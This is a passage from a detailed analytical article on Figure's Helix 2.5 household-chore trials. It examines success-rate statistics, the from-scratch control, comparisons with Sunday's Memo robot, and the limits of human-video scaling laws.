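If Figure repeated the test with the same robot, the success rate would differ slightly by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. With p = 0.564 and n = 420, it is 2.4 percentage points. About 95% of repeated tests would give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the robot's long-run rate, so the 95% confidence interval extends 4.7 points either side of 56.4%, from about 52% to 61%.

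The intervals for the separate chores are wider because each is based on only 140 trials. The five-point gap between beds and towels could easily be due to chance, but toys are too far behind for that to be likely.

All of this treats the trials as independent, which is too optimistic. Every bed-making trial in a home involves the same mattress and the same gap beside the wall, so if the robot can't get round the bed the first time, it will probably struggle the fourth time too. In the extreme case, where all 14 trials in each home ended the same way, 420 trials would give no more information than 30.

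Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation between 0 (trials in the same home are unrelated) and 1 (they always have the same result). If the correlation is 0.1, then with 14 trials per home, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + (14 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.3, so the 420 trials provide about as much information as 183 independent ones. The margin of error grows by √2.3, from 4.7 points to about 7. A fairer interval would be 49% to 64%.

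The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, though a fairly modest one. It implies that success rates in different homes have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so 40% in one home and 72% in another would both be unremarkable. If the correlation were 0.3, the margin would be between 10 and 11 points. These margins don't correct for how Figure picked the homes.

### Why results for each home matter

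Results for each home would let readers measure the correlation instead of assuming it. According to 爱范儿, Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed in the launch video that the robot had recorded a success in each of the 30 homes. But neither 爱范儿 nor 极客公园 gives the count for any single home.

The robot could succeed at least once in every home and still do poorly in some of them. If it had only a 20% chance of completing each chore in a particularly awkward house, it would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 trials.

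The claim would be more impressive if it meant that the robot succeeded at least once at every chore in every home, but the reports don't specify this. If the toy trials were spread evenly, each home would have had four or five. At a 40% success rate, the robot would then never clear the toys in about three homes just by chance, even if all 30 were equally difficult.

The success rate in each home could matter more to a buyer than the overall rate. If the robot succeeds about 56% of the time in every home, it is unreliable in general, and Figure can't avoid the problem by choosing its customers. If it succeeds 85% of the time in half of the homes and 28% of the time in the rest, the average is still about 56%, but Figure could look for what the homes with low rates have in common, such as narrow gaps beside the bed, and sell to everyone else first.

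### From whole chores to single toys

A trial failed if even one item failed, so the robot must have succeeded with individual items more often than it completed whole chores. If each toy has the same chance p of reaching the basket, independently of the others, the chance of clearing 14 toys is p¹⁴. Setting p¹⁴ = 0.40 gives p ≈ 0.937, or about 94% per toy.

The same calculation works for the four towels. For the bed, it counts the two pillows and two blanket corners as four placements and leaves out the requirement to spread the blanket.

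| Chore | Items per trial | Implied success per item | Success per item needed to complete 95% of trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 94% | 99.6% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 89% | 98.7% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 91% | 98.7% |

Toys have the lowest score for the whole chore but the highest per item. To do the job dependably, the robot would have to cut its failures from about one toy in 16 to one in 270, a 17-fold improvement (last column). Someone watching a single grasp would see little difference between 94% and 99.6%.

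The 94% figure again assumes that toys are missed independently, which is a simplification. A robot that gets stuck behind the sofa misses all the remaining toys, and if failures bunch together like this, the true rate per toy is lower than 94%. It can't be much higher, because even if every failed trial had missed exactly one toy out of 14, the rate would be just under 96%.

If the simplification is roughly right, a parent would find the floor clear 40% of the time, one toy left 38% and two left 17%. That is less discouraging than a 60% failure rate sounds, because picking up one toy takes a few seconds. A count of the items completed in failed trials would show whether these estimates are accurate.

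Someone who wants all three chores done in one visit would be less satisfied. Multiplying the three success rates (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40) gives about a 17% chance that all three succeed, or roughly one visit in six. The true figure could be somewhat higher if homes that are easy for one chore tend to be easy for the others. Figure demonstrated all three chores in a row, but at the measured rates, most first attempts to do so would have failed on at least one chore.

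### Tony Zhao's criticism

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of the rival company Sunday Robotics, responded to Figure's result by saying that useful work equals generalization plus reliability. 极客公园 reports that he focused on the 183 failures. A robot in a home may handle fragile things and share a room with children or pets, so its owner can't trust it to work alone just because it sometimes completes a chore.

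Zhao has a commercial interest in this argument. Sunday's robot, Memo, is aimed at the same households as Figure's, and investors valued Sunday at $1.15 billion earlier in 2026, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Zhao had also challenged Figure earlier, after the Helix 02 release, asking why it showed its robot handling only plastic tableware. Adcock replied with a video of the robot handling glass.

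His argument predates Figure's test, though. Two months earlier, Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) said that a robot with 60% reliability at every task may be less useful than one that does fewer valuable tasks reliably. The per-toy calculation also supports his argument, whatever his motives. Helix 2.5 transferred a good deal of skill to unfamiliar homes, but an owner would still have to check the room after every chore.

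### Sunday's 99.1% and Figure's 62%

Sunday's ACT-2 model runs Memo, a robot on a wheeled base. In homes it had not trained in, Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Sunday used one fixed checkpoint, and did not use data from the test homes or their clothes for task-specific training or to choose the model. The garments started in baskets or crumpled piles and ranged from leggings to size 8XL shirts. Sunday left out socks and underwear because people usually pair or sort them rather than fold them.

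One annotator graded each attempt, a second reviewed the grade, and a lead settled disagreements. Sunday set the grading criteria before the evaluation and published every video. Successful folds averaged 4.72 out of five stars. A fold lost a star for faults such as edges more than two inches out of line.

极客公园 warns against comparing Sunday's 99.1% with Figure's 62% for towels, because one of Sunday's attempts covers one garment, while a towel trial covers four towels and the basket. This difference explains only a little of the gap. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would succeed on four in a row about 96% of the time. Helix 2.5's 62% implies a success rate of 89% per towel, which still means about 12 times as many failures per item as Memo.

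The time limit could matter much more. Figure allowed three minutes per towel, whereas Sunday counted slower folds as successes. Memo's median was 2 minutes 13 seconds, but a tenth of its successful folds took longer than about 3 minutes 14 seconds, so between 10% and 25% of them must have exceeded three minutes. A three-minute limit on every garment would have cut Sunday's rate to between 74% and 89%, no better than Helix 2.5's implied rate per towel.

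That adjustment is a bit unfair to Memo, which was folding long-sleeved tops, a harder job than folding towels, and wasn't instructed to work quickly. If Figure let its robot share 12 minutes among four towels, most of Memo's slow folds would have passed under the same rule. The reports don't specify whether the time was shared, so the adjusted gap could be large or could disappear.

The robots and their tasks also differed. Helix 2.5 has to keep a walking body balanced, while Memo moves on wheels. Sunday had concentrated on laundry, improving ACT-2 through repeated rounds of training on robots at its own premises, whereas Figure tested three quite different chores. Zhao himself said in July that companies' robots, settings and objects differ so much that comparing them is like comparing apples and oranges, IT之家 reports.

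Sunday's quoted uncertainty of ±0.3 points also needs some caution, because it is a standard error that treats all 785 attempts as independent, and attempts in the same home may resemble each other. Sunday's write-up describes the homes as diverse but doesn't give their number, so readers can't make even the rough correction that is possible for Figure's 30 homes.

### Whether more data would raise the rate

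Figure argues that the robot will fail less as Index grows. The company pretrained models on four amounts of data, each double the last, and the action-prediction loss fell with each doubling. If Figure is right, according to 极客公园, the 56% success rate is an early result that will keep rising, and greater scale would fix most of the remaining failures. Figure plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over 12 months and to expand its collection a hundredfold, according to 爱范儿.

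A small fall in loss means a model has become slightly better at predicting the robot's next movement, but the robot may still fail to get the last toy out from under the sofa. The reports of Figure's experiment give no household success rates for the four models, so they don't show how much a given fall in loss helps the robot finish chores.

The best support for Figure's case comes from its rival Sunday, which measured both loss and laundry success as it varied the amount of pretraining data. Like Figure's, that data came from people. The robot succeeded 75.6% of the time with a carefully selected eighth of the data, 87.9% with a quarter, 92.3% with half and 99.1% with the full dataset. The loss fell at each step, so better prediction did go with more success, at least on that robot and that chore.

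The same experiment shows that hours of video are a poor measure of progress. When Sunday sampled the data uniformly, half of the dataset gave only 64.1%, less than the eighth selected for quality. Besides pretraining, Sunday also credits running its robots repeatedly, finding failures and training on them, and it reports that the improvements carry over to unfamiliar homes. Figure might gain more from training on its 183 failures than from collecting another million hours of cooking and cleaning video.

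The benefit of a hundredfold expansion in data depends on the share of remaining failures that each doubling removes, which nobody has published for Helix 2.5. A hundredfold expansion is between six and seven doublings, so each would have to remove about 35% of the remaining failures per toy to reach the 17-fold improvement needed for the toy chore. If each removed only 20%, a hundredfold expansion would raise success on the toy chore to about 82%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 7,000 times the original data.

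### Leaving the robot to work alone

Speed matters much less if nobody has to watch the robot. Figure's time limits allowed about half an hour for the three chores together. That is fine while the family is out, but someone who had to stand beside the robot for that long would be better off doing the chores themselves. Laundry is even slower. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) notes that some home robots need several minutes for one garment, and at Memo's average pace a load of 20 garments would take about 46 minutes.

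A robot that could detect when it hadn't finished a job would be far more useful at the same level of skill. If Helix 2.5 went round the living room again after each failed attempt, with the same 94% chance of picking up each toy it had missed, two passes would clear the room about 95% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because the robot will probably fail twice on a toy wedged behind a radiator. But it suggests that checking the room and trying again could be an easier way to clear the floor than near-perfect grasping. If a second pass doesn't help, the robot could at least message its owner.

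#### Which failures do harm

Laundry is a forgiving first chore for a robot. According to 凤凰网科技, Ayanna Howard, a roboticist who heads Spelman College, points out that a robot usually damages nothing when it drops a garment. The robot can also stay in one spot while a person brings the clothes, which avoids much of the difficulty of moving around a home.

Mistakes with the towels, pillows and soft toys in Figure's test would usually do little harm too. Walking is riskier, because a 61 kg robot that loses power could fall on someone nearby. Sunday chose a rolling base for Memo partly for this reason. Robotics & Automation News reported that the robot stays stable if the power fails. However, wheels need more open floor than legs do.

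Some harmful mistakes might not count as failures. The toy chore requires all the toys to end up in the basket, but the conditions PyTorchKR lists include no penalty for putting other things in with them. A robot that put a hearing aid in the basket with the toys might pass, although for an owner who came home to a room that looked tidy, this would be worse than finding a toy on the rug.

#### Children, pets and rare accidents

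According to 凤凰网科技, Matei Ciocarlie, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, calls the home the "ultimate unstructured environment". Children and pets make a home harder for a robot because they move. A child may take a toy back out of the basket or run behind the robot as it steps away from the bed, and a cat may be asleep under the blanket the robot is about to pull flat. The accounts of Figure's trials don't mention children or animals in the rooms. Sunday shows videos of Memo working near a child and coping with deliberate disturbances, but doesn't give a separate success rate for these situations.

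Even 420 trials without a dangerous incident would be weak evidence of safety. If n independent trials produce no incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or one in 140 for 420 trials. A family using the robot for three chores a day would start nearly 1,100 chores a year, so the upper limit would be almost eight incidents a year. Getting that limit below one a year would take about 3,300 trials without an incident. Figure's test may not have been free of incidents, since some of the 183 failures could have been safety interventions.

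#### Robots in occupied homes

Longer stays with families would produce this kind of evidence. It is unclear whether Figure has put Helix 2.5 into occupied homes since September. The company Sunday sent its robot Memo to 20 households from its waiting list in the autumn, and 周 (2026) reports the first results in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Over several weeks, Memo carried out 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, with no hardware failures and no extra training for the new homes. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time.

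That last figure reflects how long remote operators intervened, not how often the robot succeeded. At the average speed Sunday measured in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is less than nine minutes. 周 adds that the average intervention lasted under three minutes, so an operator probably stepped in at least three times. This is very little help for 121 jobs, but someone had to be available to give it, presumably with a view into the family's home through the robot's cameras.

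The 99.8% also doesn't measure how well Memo folded the clothes. A typical job involved about 15 garments, so if Memo matched its 99.1% from July, about one job in eight would have included at least one garment it failed to fold and stack. Most owners could accept that, and people who joined a waiting list for a home robot are probably more tolerant of mistakes than most.

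## Whether pretraining on human data caused the gain

Either stage of Helix 2.5's training could explain its success in the homes. The task-specific data may have been varied enough on its own, with Index adding very little. To find out, Figure trained the from-scratch policy, which started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on Index.

PyTorchKR reports that everything else stayed the same: the architecture, the task-specific data, the test conditions, and training settings such as how much each step changes the weights.

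| Chore | From-scratch successes | From-scratch rate | Helix 2.5 rate | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 5% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 9% | 62% | 7.3 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 | 11% | 67% | 5.9 |
| All three chores | 35 of 420 | 8% | 56% | 6.8 |

Figure's write-up gives the from-scratch total as 9% in the text and 8% in the chart. The counts give 8.3%, so the chart is right, and it's not clear where the 9% came from. IT之家 reported a rise from 8% to 56%, while Koetsier and most other writers used 9%. 爱范儿 put the improvement at 522%, which matches a rise from 9% to 56%. The counts give 577%, so using 9% makes Figure's result look slightly worse than it was.

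### Could the gap be luck?

The two success rates differ by 48 percentage points. If all the trials were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from 43 to 54 points. Similarity between trials in the same home hardly weakens this result. Even in the extreme case, with only 30 independent results per policy, the standard error would be about 10 points, less than a quarter of the difference.

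Those calculations cover luck in the trials but not luck in training. Two networks that start from different random weights can end up with different skills, even when they learn from the same data. The accounts of Figure's test describe only one from-scratch policy per chore, so nobody can measure this variation. But Figure trained a separate pair of policies for each chore, and the pretrained policy beat the from-scratch one by at least 35 points every time, so bad luck in training is unlikely to explain all three gaps.

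Even if a helper scattered the toys slightly more favorably for Helix 2.5, that probably could not have produced a gap this large either. Pretraining on Index almost certainly caused most of the difference between the two policies.

### How the scoring magnifies the ratio

Success on the toy task rose eightfold with pretraining, but success per toy rose much less. The per-toy calculation used earlier for Helix 2.5 gives about 81% for the policy trained from scratch and 94% for the pretrained one.

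| Chore | Implied success per item, from scratch | Implied success per item, Helix 2.5 | Reduction in failures per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tidying toys | 81% | 94% | 3.0 times |
| Folding towels | 54% | 89% | 4.1 times |
| Making the bed | 58% | 91% | 4.4 times |

This measure reverses the ranking. Toys show the largest ratio between whole-chore success rates but the smallest reduction in failures per item. "Three to four times fewer mistakes" probably describes Index's effect on the robot better than "six times the success", though the improvement is still large.

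The from-scratch policy put away between about 5% and 93% of the toys, depending on whether it put away none or missed only one in each failed trial. Partial scores would narrow this range.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *EgoScale*, a study led by NVIDIA, but gave the robot partial credit for each stage of a task it reached. They pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video, then tested it on five dexterous tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Pretraining raised the average score by more than 55% compared with training from scratch, so human data can help a great deal even when scoring isn't all-or-nothing.

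### What the control leaves open

Random weights are a weak baseline because the from-scratch policy had to learn both what a pillow looks like and how to move one from the same limited set of recordings. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post from another robotics company, describes vision-language models as the usual starting point, and Figure used one for Helix 02.

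A more useful baseline would have been a third policy that started from a vision-language model and learned from the same task-specific data. If it had completed 15% of the trials, that would have suggested that Index was essential, whereas 50% would have meant that most of the gain came from visual training, which a company can do much more cheaply with pictures from the web. Figure's published comparison doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

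Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that the movements matter as well as the pictures. Their model learned from the videos together with estimates of how people's wrists and fingers moved. When the researchers kept the wrist movements but left out the finger movements, the robot did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. The model had still learned from video of people handling objects, but the video did not make up for the missing finger movements.

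#### Human data or robot data

Figure's experiment also doesn't compare pretraining on human data with pretraining on robot data. An equally large set of robot recordings might have worked better, but it might be too expensive to make. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that steering robots by remote control takes a robot and an operator for every hour of data, and as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

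*HumanScale* (2026) made this comparison with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours of each kind of data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises the result as showing that human data can outperform the same number of hours of robot data. This is a little surprising, since a recording of a robot folding towels should teach a robot more about that task than footage of a person does. *HumanScale* attributes the benefit of more human footage to its variety, as each added hour brings new objects, skills and rooms. In pretraining, variety may matter more than showing a body like the robot's, which robot recordings can do later.

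Pretraining on human data also appears to help humanoids. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that learned from videos of human hands, then from recordings of whole-body movement, and finally from robot data. With the robot data unchanged, leaving out the whole-body stage lowered real-world success by 40.0 percentage points, while leaving out the hand videos lowered it by 12.5. Recordings of whole-body movement may therefore be more useful than hand videos for a robot that has to walk round a bed.

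#### A baseline that depends on the amount of data

The from-scratch policy's score reflects the amount of task-specific data as much as the lack of Index. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a cheap robot arm learned to pick up an object and put it down among distracting ones. A policy trained from scratch succeeded in one of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100, so testing it only after 12 would have made the method look useless.

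Figure has not disclosed how much task-specific data it used, so its from-scratch policy may have been at a similarly early point. More data might have narrowed the gap considerably. Additional data from the same few rooms would have helped less, because Figure's policy also had to work in new homes, unlike the arm in that experiment.

Using identical training settings can also favour one policy. A network with random weights usually needs larger adjustments and longer training than one that already works fairly well. If Figure had chosen the settings to suit the pretrained model, the from-scratch policy might have stopped learning too early. Zheng and colleagues matched one such setting to the starting point. They froze the image-processing part of the network if the model had already trained on matched human and robot recordings, and kept training it otherwise. The fairest test would give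 each policy the settings that suit it best.

#### General experience or practice at the chores

Index included some footage of the three chores, up to 1.90% of the data for each. The control compares pretraining on all of Index with pretraining on none of it, so it can't show how much footage of chores like making beds helped compared with footage of people cooking, shopping and repairing cars. Figure could have tested this by removing every clip of the three chores and pretraining again. If success had stayed near 56%, that would have been strong evidence that broad experience carries over to specific chores.

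According to 腾讯科技, Figure also credits Index for the robot's stepping back and trying again after a failed grasp. That is plausible, since people in ordinary video often fumble and recover. But the reports don't include recovery counts for either policy, and the from-scratch policy may have tried again just as often with less success.

### The comparison with Helix 02

Figure's claim to have halved the cost of teaching a chore rests on its other comparison, in which Helix 2.5 reached similar success to a Helix 02 policy with half as much task-specific data. This comparison is much looser than the control experiment. Besides pretraining, at least these things differed:

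- Helix 02 began with a vision-language model, and Helix 2.5 did not.
- Figure collected the Helix 02 data at the test site and the Helix 2.5 data elsewhere.
- One policy worked in a single place and the other in 30.
- Eight months separated the two releases, long enough for the company's operators to get better at recording demonstrations.

The architecture may have changed as well. Figure gave Helix 02 a network that reads every camera and touch sensor and controls every joint, but the reports don't describe the design of Helix 2.5 in comparable detail. Some of the reduction in data could come from a better network or cleaner demonstrations.

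Two of the differences make the result more impressive, because Helix 2.5 performed comparably without starting from a vision-language model or practising on site. A fairer test would probably have shown a reduction of more than half.

Helix 2.5's success rates ranged from 40% for toys to 67% for beds. If "similar success" means that Helix 02 had rates close to these under the same scoring rules, the older policy also failed roughly a third of the time or more, in a room it had trained in. Many of Helix 2.5's failures may therefore be due mostly to how hard the chores are for a humanoid anywhere, rather than to the homes being unfamiliar. This is an inference, because the reports don't give Helix 02's success rate or number of trials.

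#### What "half the cost" leaves out

Figure's claim about cost covers the data for one chore, not what the company spent on Index. By August it had paid contributors $15 million, not counting staff and computers. Halving the recordings for three chores could not save enough to cover that.

Index could be worth its cost if it removes the need to collect new data in every home. Suppose recording one chore in one home takes 33 hours, as in the earlier example, and an operator with a robot costs $50 an hour. Each collection would cost $1,650, so $15 million would cover about 9,100 collections, or three chores in roughly 3,000 homes. The hourly cost is a guess, and later visits should take less time than the first. Still, a company that hopes to sell tens of thousands of robots would be better off paying for Index, provided the robots then do the chores well enough for customers to keep them.

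### Figure's scaling law

If Index caused the gain, the next question is how much more of it would help. Figure said in August that generalization is "a Data Problem", and in September it supported that claim with its experiment on four amounts of pretraining data.

Each of the four datasets contained all of the smaller ones, and the largest was eight times the size of the smallest. Figure kept the model the same size, fine-tuned each version on the same task-specific data, and measured its action-prediction loss.

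Potter describes how engineers calculate this kind of loss. They give the model the camera images and the state of the robot's body from one moment in a recording. The model predicts the next action, typically as a set of joint angles, and the engineers compare the prediction with what the robot did. The loss is the average error over many moments.

Loss fell regularly enough as Figure's models got larger for the company to forecast the largest model's loss from the three smaller ones. According to 极客公园, the forecast missed by 0.54% of the range in loss across all four models.

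Suppose the loss fell from 0.0300 with the smallest dataset to 0.0270 with the largest. Figure's prediction error, 0.54% of that 0.0030 range, would be less than 0.00002. Figure could have divided the error by the loss itself and reported 0.06%, so dividing by the range was fairly strict. If each doubling lowered the loss by the same amount, the last one accounts for a third of the range, and Figure predicted that final drop to within about 2%.

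#### How far the line can run

That forecast looked only one doubling ahead. The hundredfold expansion of Index that Figure plans would take between six and seven.

Zheng and colleagues published a formula that shows why this matters. Using between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, they found that the loss followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where D is the amount of data. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula produces sensible values only if D is in thousands of hours, because otherwise the loss at 20,000 hours would be negative. Each doubling then lowers the loss by about 0.002. The fit is nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line.

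But the line can't continue forever, because an average squared error can't fall below zero. It would reach zero at about 3 million hours, or between 1 and 15 million allowing for rounding in the published numbers. In August, Figure's app was collecting raw video fast enough to pass 3 million hours in ten weeks. Figure's curve will differ because it used a different model and dataset, but any straight line of this kind must bend before the error reaches zero.

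Generalist instead fitted a power law, in which each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor rather than subtracting the same amount. The loss therefore falls by less with each doubling and never reaches zero. The two curves can look almost the same over an eightfold range but differ widely over a thousandfold one.

Model size may set another limit. Generalist found that a model with 1 billion weights stopped improving with new data fairly early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Figure kept its model size fixed, so its experiment can't show when a larger Index would need a larger model. 腾讯科技 also notes that the experiment doesn't show whether bigger robot models are better.

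Training length can also distort comparisons between models trained on different amounts of data. A network that sees a small dataset too many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new data rises. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* reports that larger datasets reached their lowest loss later in training. If Figure trained all four models for the same number of steps and compared only the final weights, it may have exaggerated the benefit of more data. Comparing each model at its lowest loss on new data avoids this, but the reports don't specify which method Figure used.

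### Why a lower loss may not clear the floor

Figure forecast the model's loss, but nobody has shown that it can forecast how many living rooms the robot will tidy. Koetsier nevertheless writes that Figure can forecast "performance gains" to four decimal places, and 爱范儿 describes the robot's performance in unfamiliar places as predictable.

The loss weights every moment equally. During most of a toy trial, the robot is walking or moving its arm through empty air, where small errors are harmless. Success depends on the half-second when the fingers close. A model could therefore lower its average loss by predicting the walking better and still drop just as many toys.

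Sometimes a lower loss even goes with worse behaviour. Suppose a robot faces a table leg that people pass on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If left is −1 and right is +1, a model that always predicts 0, straight ahead, has an average squared error of 1 and walks into the table leg. A model that always goes left avoids it but has an average squared error of 2, because it is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Modern policies can represent several options, which reduces this problem. Besides prediction error, Generalist tracks a measure that better captures whether a model commits to one option.

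Recordings also stay close to what a competent demonstrator did. Once the robot has knocked the basket over, the scene may be unlike anything in the data, which makes another mistake more likely. The loss doesn't measure how these errors build up, because the engineers return the model to the recorded path at every step. *Open-HumanWAM* therefore evaluates human pretraining by whether a robot completes tasks in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with each action affecting what the robot faces next.

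The recordings Figure used to measure the loss before the test can't have come from the 30 homes, because the company had collected no data there. They presumably came from the same places as the task-specific data. Unless Figure set aside whole locations, its scaling law describes prediction in rooms that were already in the model's training data.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the relationship even less linear. Raising the success rate per toy from 80% to 90% would raise the chance of succeeding with all 14 toys from 4% to 23%. Going from 90% to 99% per toy would raise that chance from 23% to 87%. Steady improvement in the robot's movements could therefore add few successes for a long time and then a great many.

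Other companies have measured both quantities. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, closely following the fall in loss. This is good evidence that the link is real for tabletop tasks, but the score can't keep rising at the same pace, because about three more doublings of the video hours would take it past its maximum of 1. Generalist also found higher success on real robots after more pretraining, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were judging. Sunday's laundry results, described earlier, fit the same pattern.

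The curve of household success for Helix 2.5 itself has only two points, 8% without Index and 56% with it. That is too few to show whether the curve is still climbing or has begun to flatten.

### Whether Figure was first

Figure calls its result the first human-to-robot scaling law measured on a humanoid. Without the last three words, the claim would be wrong.

Generalist published a scaling law ten months earlier, based on 270,000 hours of data. Its models, too, predicted the next action better after fine-tuning when they were pretrained on more data, in all 16 groups of tasks it tried. The news article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that much of that data came from people wearing pincers that recorded their movements. A pincer on a person's hand moves much like a robot's gripper, so learning from it is easier than learning from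 bare hands. Whether this counts as "human-to-robot" depends partly on how one defines the term.

In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a study that used ordinary video of hands. They tested their models on the Galaxea R1 Pro, which they call a wheeled humanoid, but they used only its arms and hands and kept its base and torso still. They measured the loss on human video, whereas Figure measured it on the robot's actions. In June, *HumanScale* closed that gap by reporting a law for robot actions after fine-tuning. In August, *Motus2* (2026) extended the human-video result to recordings from paired cameras, which capture depth.

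| Work | Date | Pretraining data compared | Where the loss was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | November 2025 | Parts of a 270,000-hour collection | Actions in 16 groups of tasks, after fine-tuning |
| Zheng and colleagues | February 2026 | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Human hand movements |
| *HumanScale* | June 2026 | 100 to 5,000 hours | Robot actions, after fine-tuning |
| *Motus2* | August 2026 | 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Human hand movements |
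| Figure | September 2026 | One to eight times an undisclosed amount | Humanoid actions, after fine-tuning |

Figure may well have been the first to measure such a law on a humanoid that walks and uses its whole body, though that is a narrow distinction. Several groups using different robots and datasets had already found that more human data lowers the loss, which makes Figure's curve easier to believe.

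Generalist also concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume, and *Open-HumanWAM* treats variety as something to scale separately from hours. Results from a hundred times as much footage of the same kitchens would probably fall short of Figure's forecast.

### The $3.5 billion bet

Figure is spending as though the curve will continue. The $3.5 billion in its agreement with Nscale is an initial commitment, and the long-term plan allows for up to 100,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. That is nearly 400 times the 256 earlier-generation chips that Zheng and colleagues used to pretrain their model. 极客公园 reports that Figure's latest funding round raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Unless the round raised several billion dollars, Figure will need more money from investors or customers to pay for the computing.

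Koetsier asks whether the robot could reach 95% within a few months. The scaling law isn't enough to answer that, but Figure could get much closer to an answer with little extra effort, because it has already fine-tuned the four models from the scaling experiment. Testing each in 420 household trials would take 1,680 trials in total, twice as many as in the September test, and would show how success changes as Index grows. Figure has time to do this before the first Nscale machines start work.

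## What was unfamiliar to the robot and what was not

Pretraining on Index helped the robot work in homes it had never entered, but those homes were new to it only in certain respects. Physical Intelligence points out that robots must generalize at many levels. A robot that can work in an unfamiliar bedroom may still fail when its owner asks for something new. At least seven things can differ between a robot's training and its work in a home.

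| What could be new | Did the test cover it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Home and layout | Yes | A bedroom the robot had never entered, with little space on one side of the bed |
| Individual objects | Yes, for toys, towels and bedding | A bath towel that did not appear in the task-specific data |
| Starting arrangement | Yes | A toy that landed on the sofa in one trial and by the door in the next |
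| Type of object | Only slightly, if at all | A T-shirt in place of a towel |
| Chore | No | Loading a washing machine with no task-specific data for it |
| Instruction | Apparently not | "Put away the soft toys and leave the blocks" |
| People or animals | Not as a condition that Figure varied or scored | Somebody reading on the sofa while the robot collects toys around their feet |

### Rooms, towels and toys

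Figure changed the home, the objects and their starting positions at once. This suits a household test because a customer's home would differ from the training data in the same three ways, but nobody can tell which change caused the most failures. The success rate would be 56% whether most failures came from unfamiliar rooms or from new objects such as towels.

The robot had to fill a basket in two of the three chores, and that basket may have been familiar. PyTorchKR lists toys, towels and bedding as the items that Figure kept out of the task-specific data, but it doesn't list the basket. Figure may have brought the basket it had used in training to every home. This is a small point, since a family could easily buy the same basket.

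Deciding when an object counts as a new type is harder. One reasonable rule is that an object is a new type if the robot has to move differently to handle it. By this rule, the towel trials stayed within one type, because thick and thin towels are both rectangles and can be folded the same way. A T-shirt would be a new type because its sleeves have to be tucked in first. Toys vary more, since a hand closes differently on a plush rabbit than on a plastic train. Some of the test toys may have needed grasps that the robot had never practised, but the reports don't list the toys used in training or in the test.

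### Chores, instructions and people

The robot didn't have to work out which chore to do. Each checkpoint did only one chore, such as making the bed, so an engineer chose the chore by loading its checkpoint. Figure reported that the first Helix could carry out new goals given in ordinary language, though only with its upper body. An owner will want a robot that can both walk around the house and understand "leave the blocks out, she's still playing with them".

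Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test of whether a robot can do a chore it wasn't trained on. The robot has to enter a random house, find the kitchen and the coffee machine, work out how the machine operates, and make coffee. In *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) judges that Helix 2.5 has passed only the first stage. It can act in rooms it doesn't know, but it did chores that Figure had chosen in advance.

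Helix 2.5 probably couldn't have attempted the coffee. Figure pretrained it only on human recordings, so the model had presumably never controlled a Figure 03 before fine-tuning. It then learned to control the robot and to make a bed in the same stage of training. The accounts of the training don't describe a version that had learned to control the robot without also specialising in one chore.

Adcock talks of a "holy grail", but according to 腾讯科技, Figure stresses in its write-up that the result doesn't mean the company has solved general-purpose humanoids. Figure calls Helix 2.5 the first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places.

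智东西's account of the basket handover shows that people were in the room for at least part of the filming, and somebody had to be ready to step in for safety during scored trials. These people presumably knew to keep out of the robot's way, whereas a resident looking for her keys would block its path without thinking about it.

### How different the homes were

A home can be new to the robot and still be quite ordinary. Suppose the beds in the task-specific data were 50 to 70 cm high. A 60 cm test bed would then require only interpolation, a movement between those the robot had practised. A mattress on a 25 cm platform would require extrapolation, a movement outside the practised range, which learned policies tend to be much worse at. The reports give no measurements for either set of beds, so the 30 homes could have been a demanding test or a fairly easy one.

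The reporter for 极客公园, who was otherwise impressed, described the 30 homes in the film as well-lit show homes. Show homes lack the dim corners and crowded floors that make housework hard for a robot, so the remark deserves some weight. But cameras automatically brighten dark rooms, so film is poor evidence about lighting, and Figure lists lighting among the things that varied in the living rooms. A light-meter reading and a few photographs from each home would easily settle the question.

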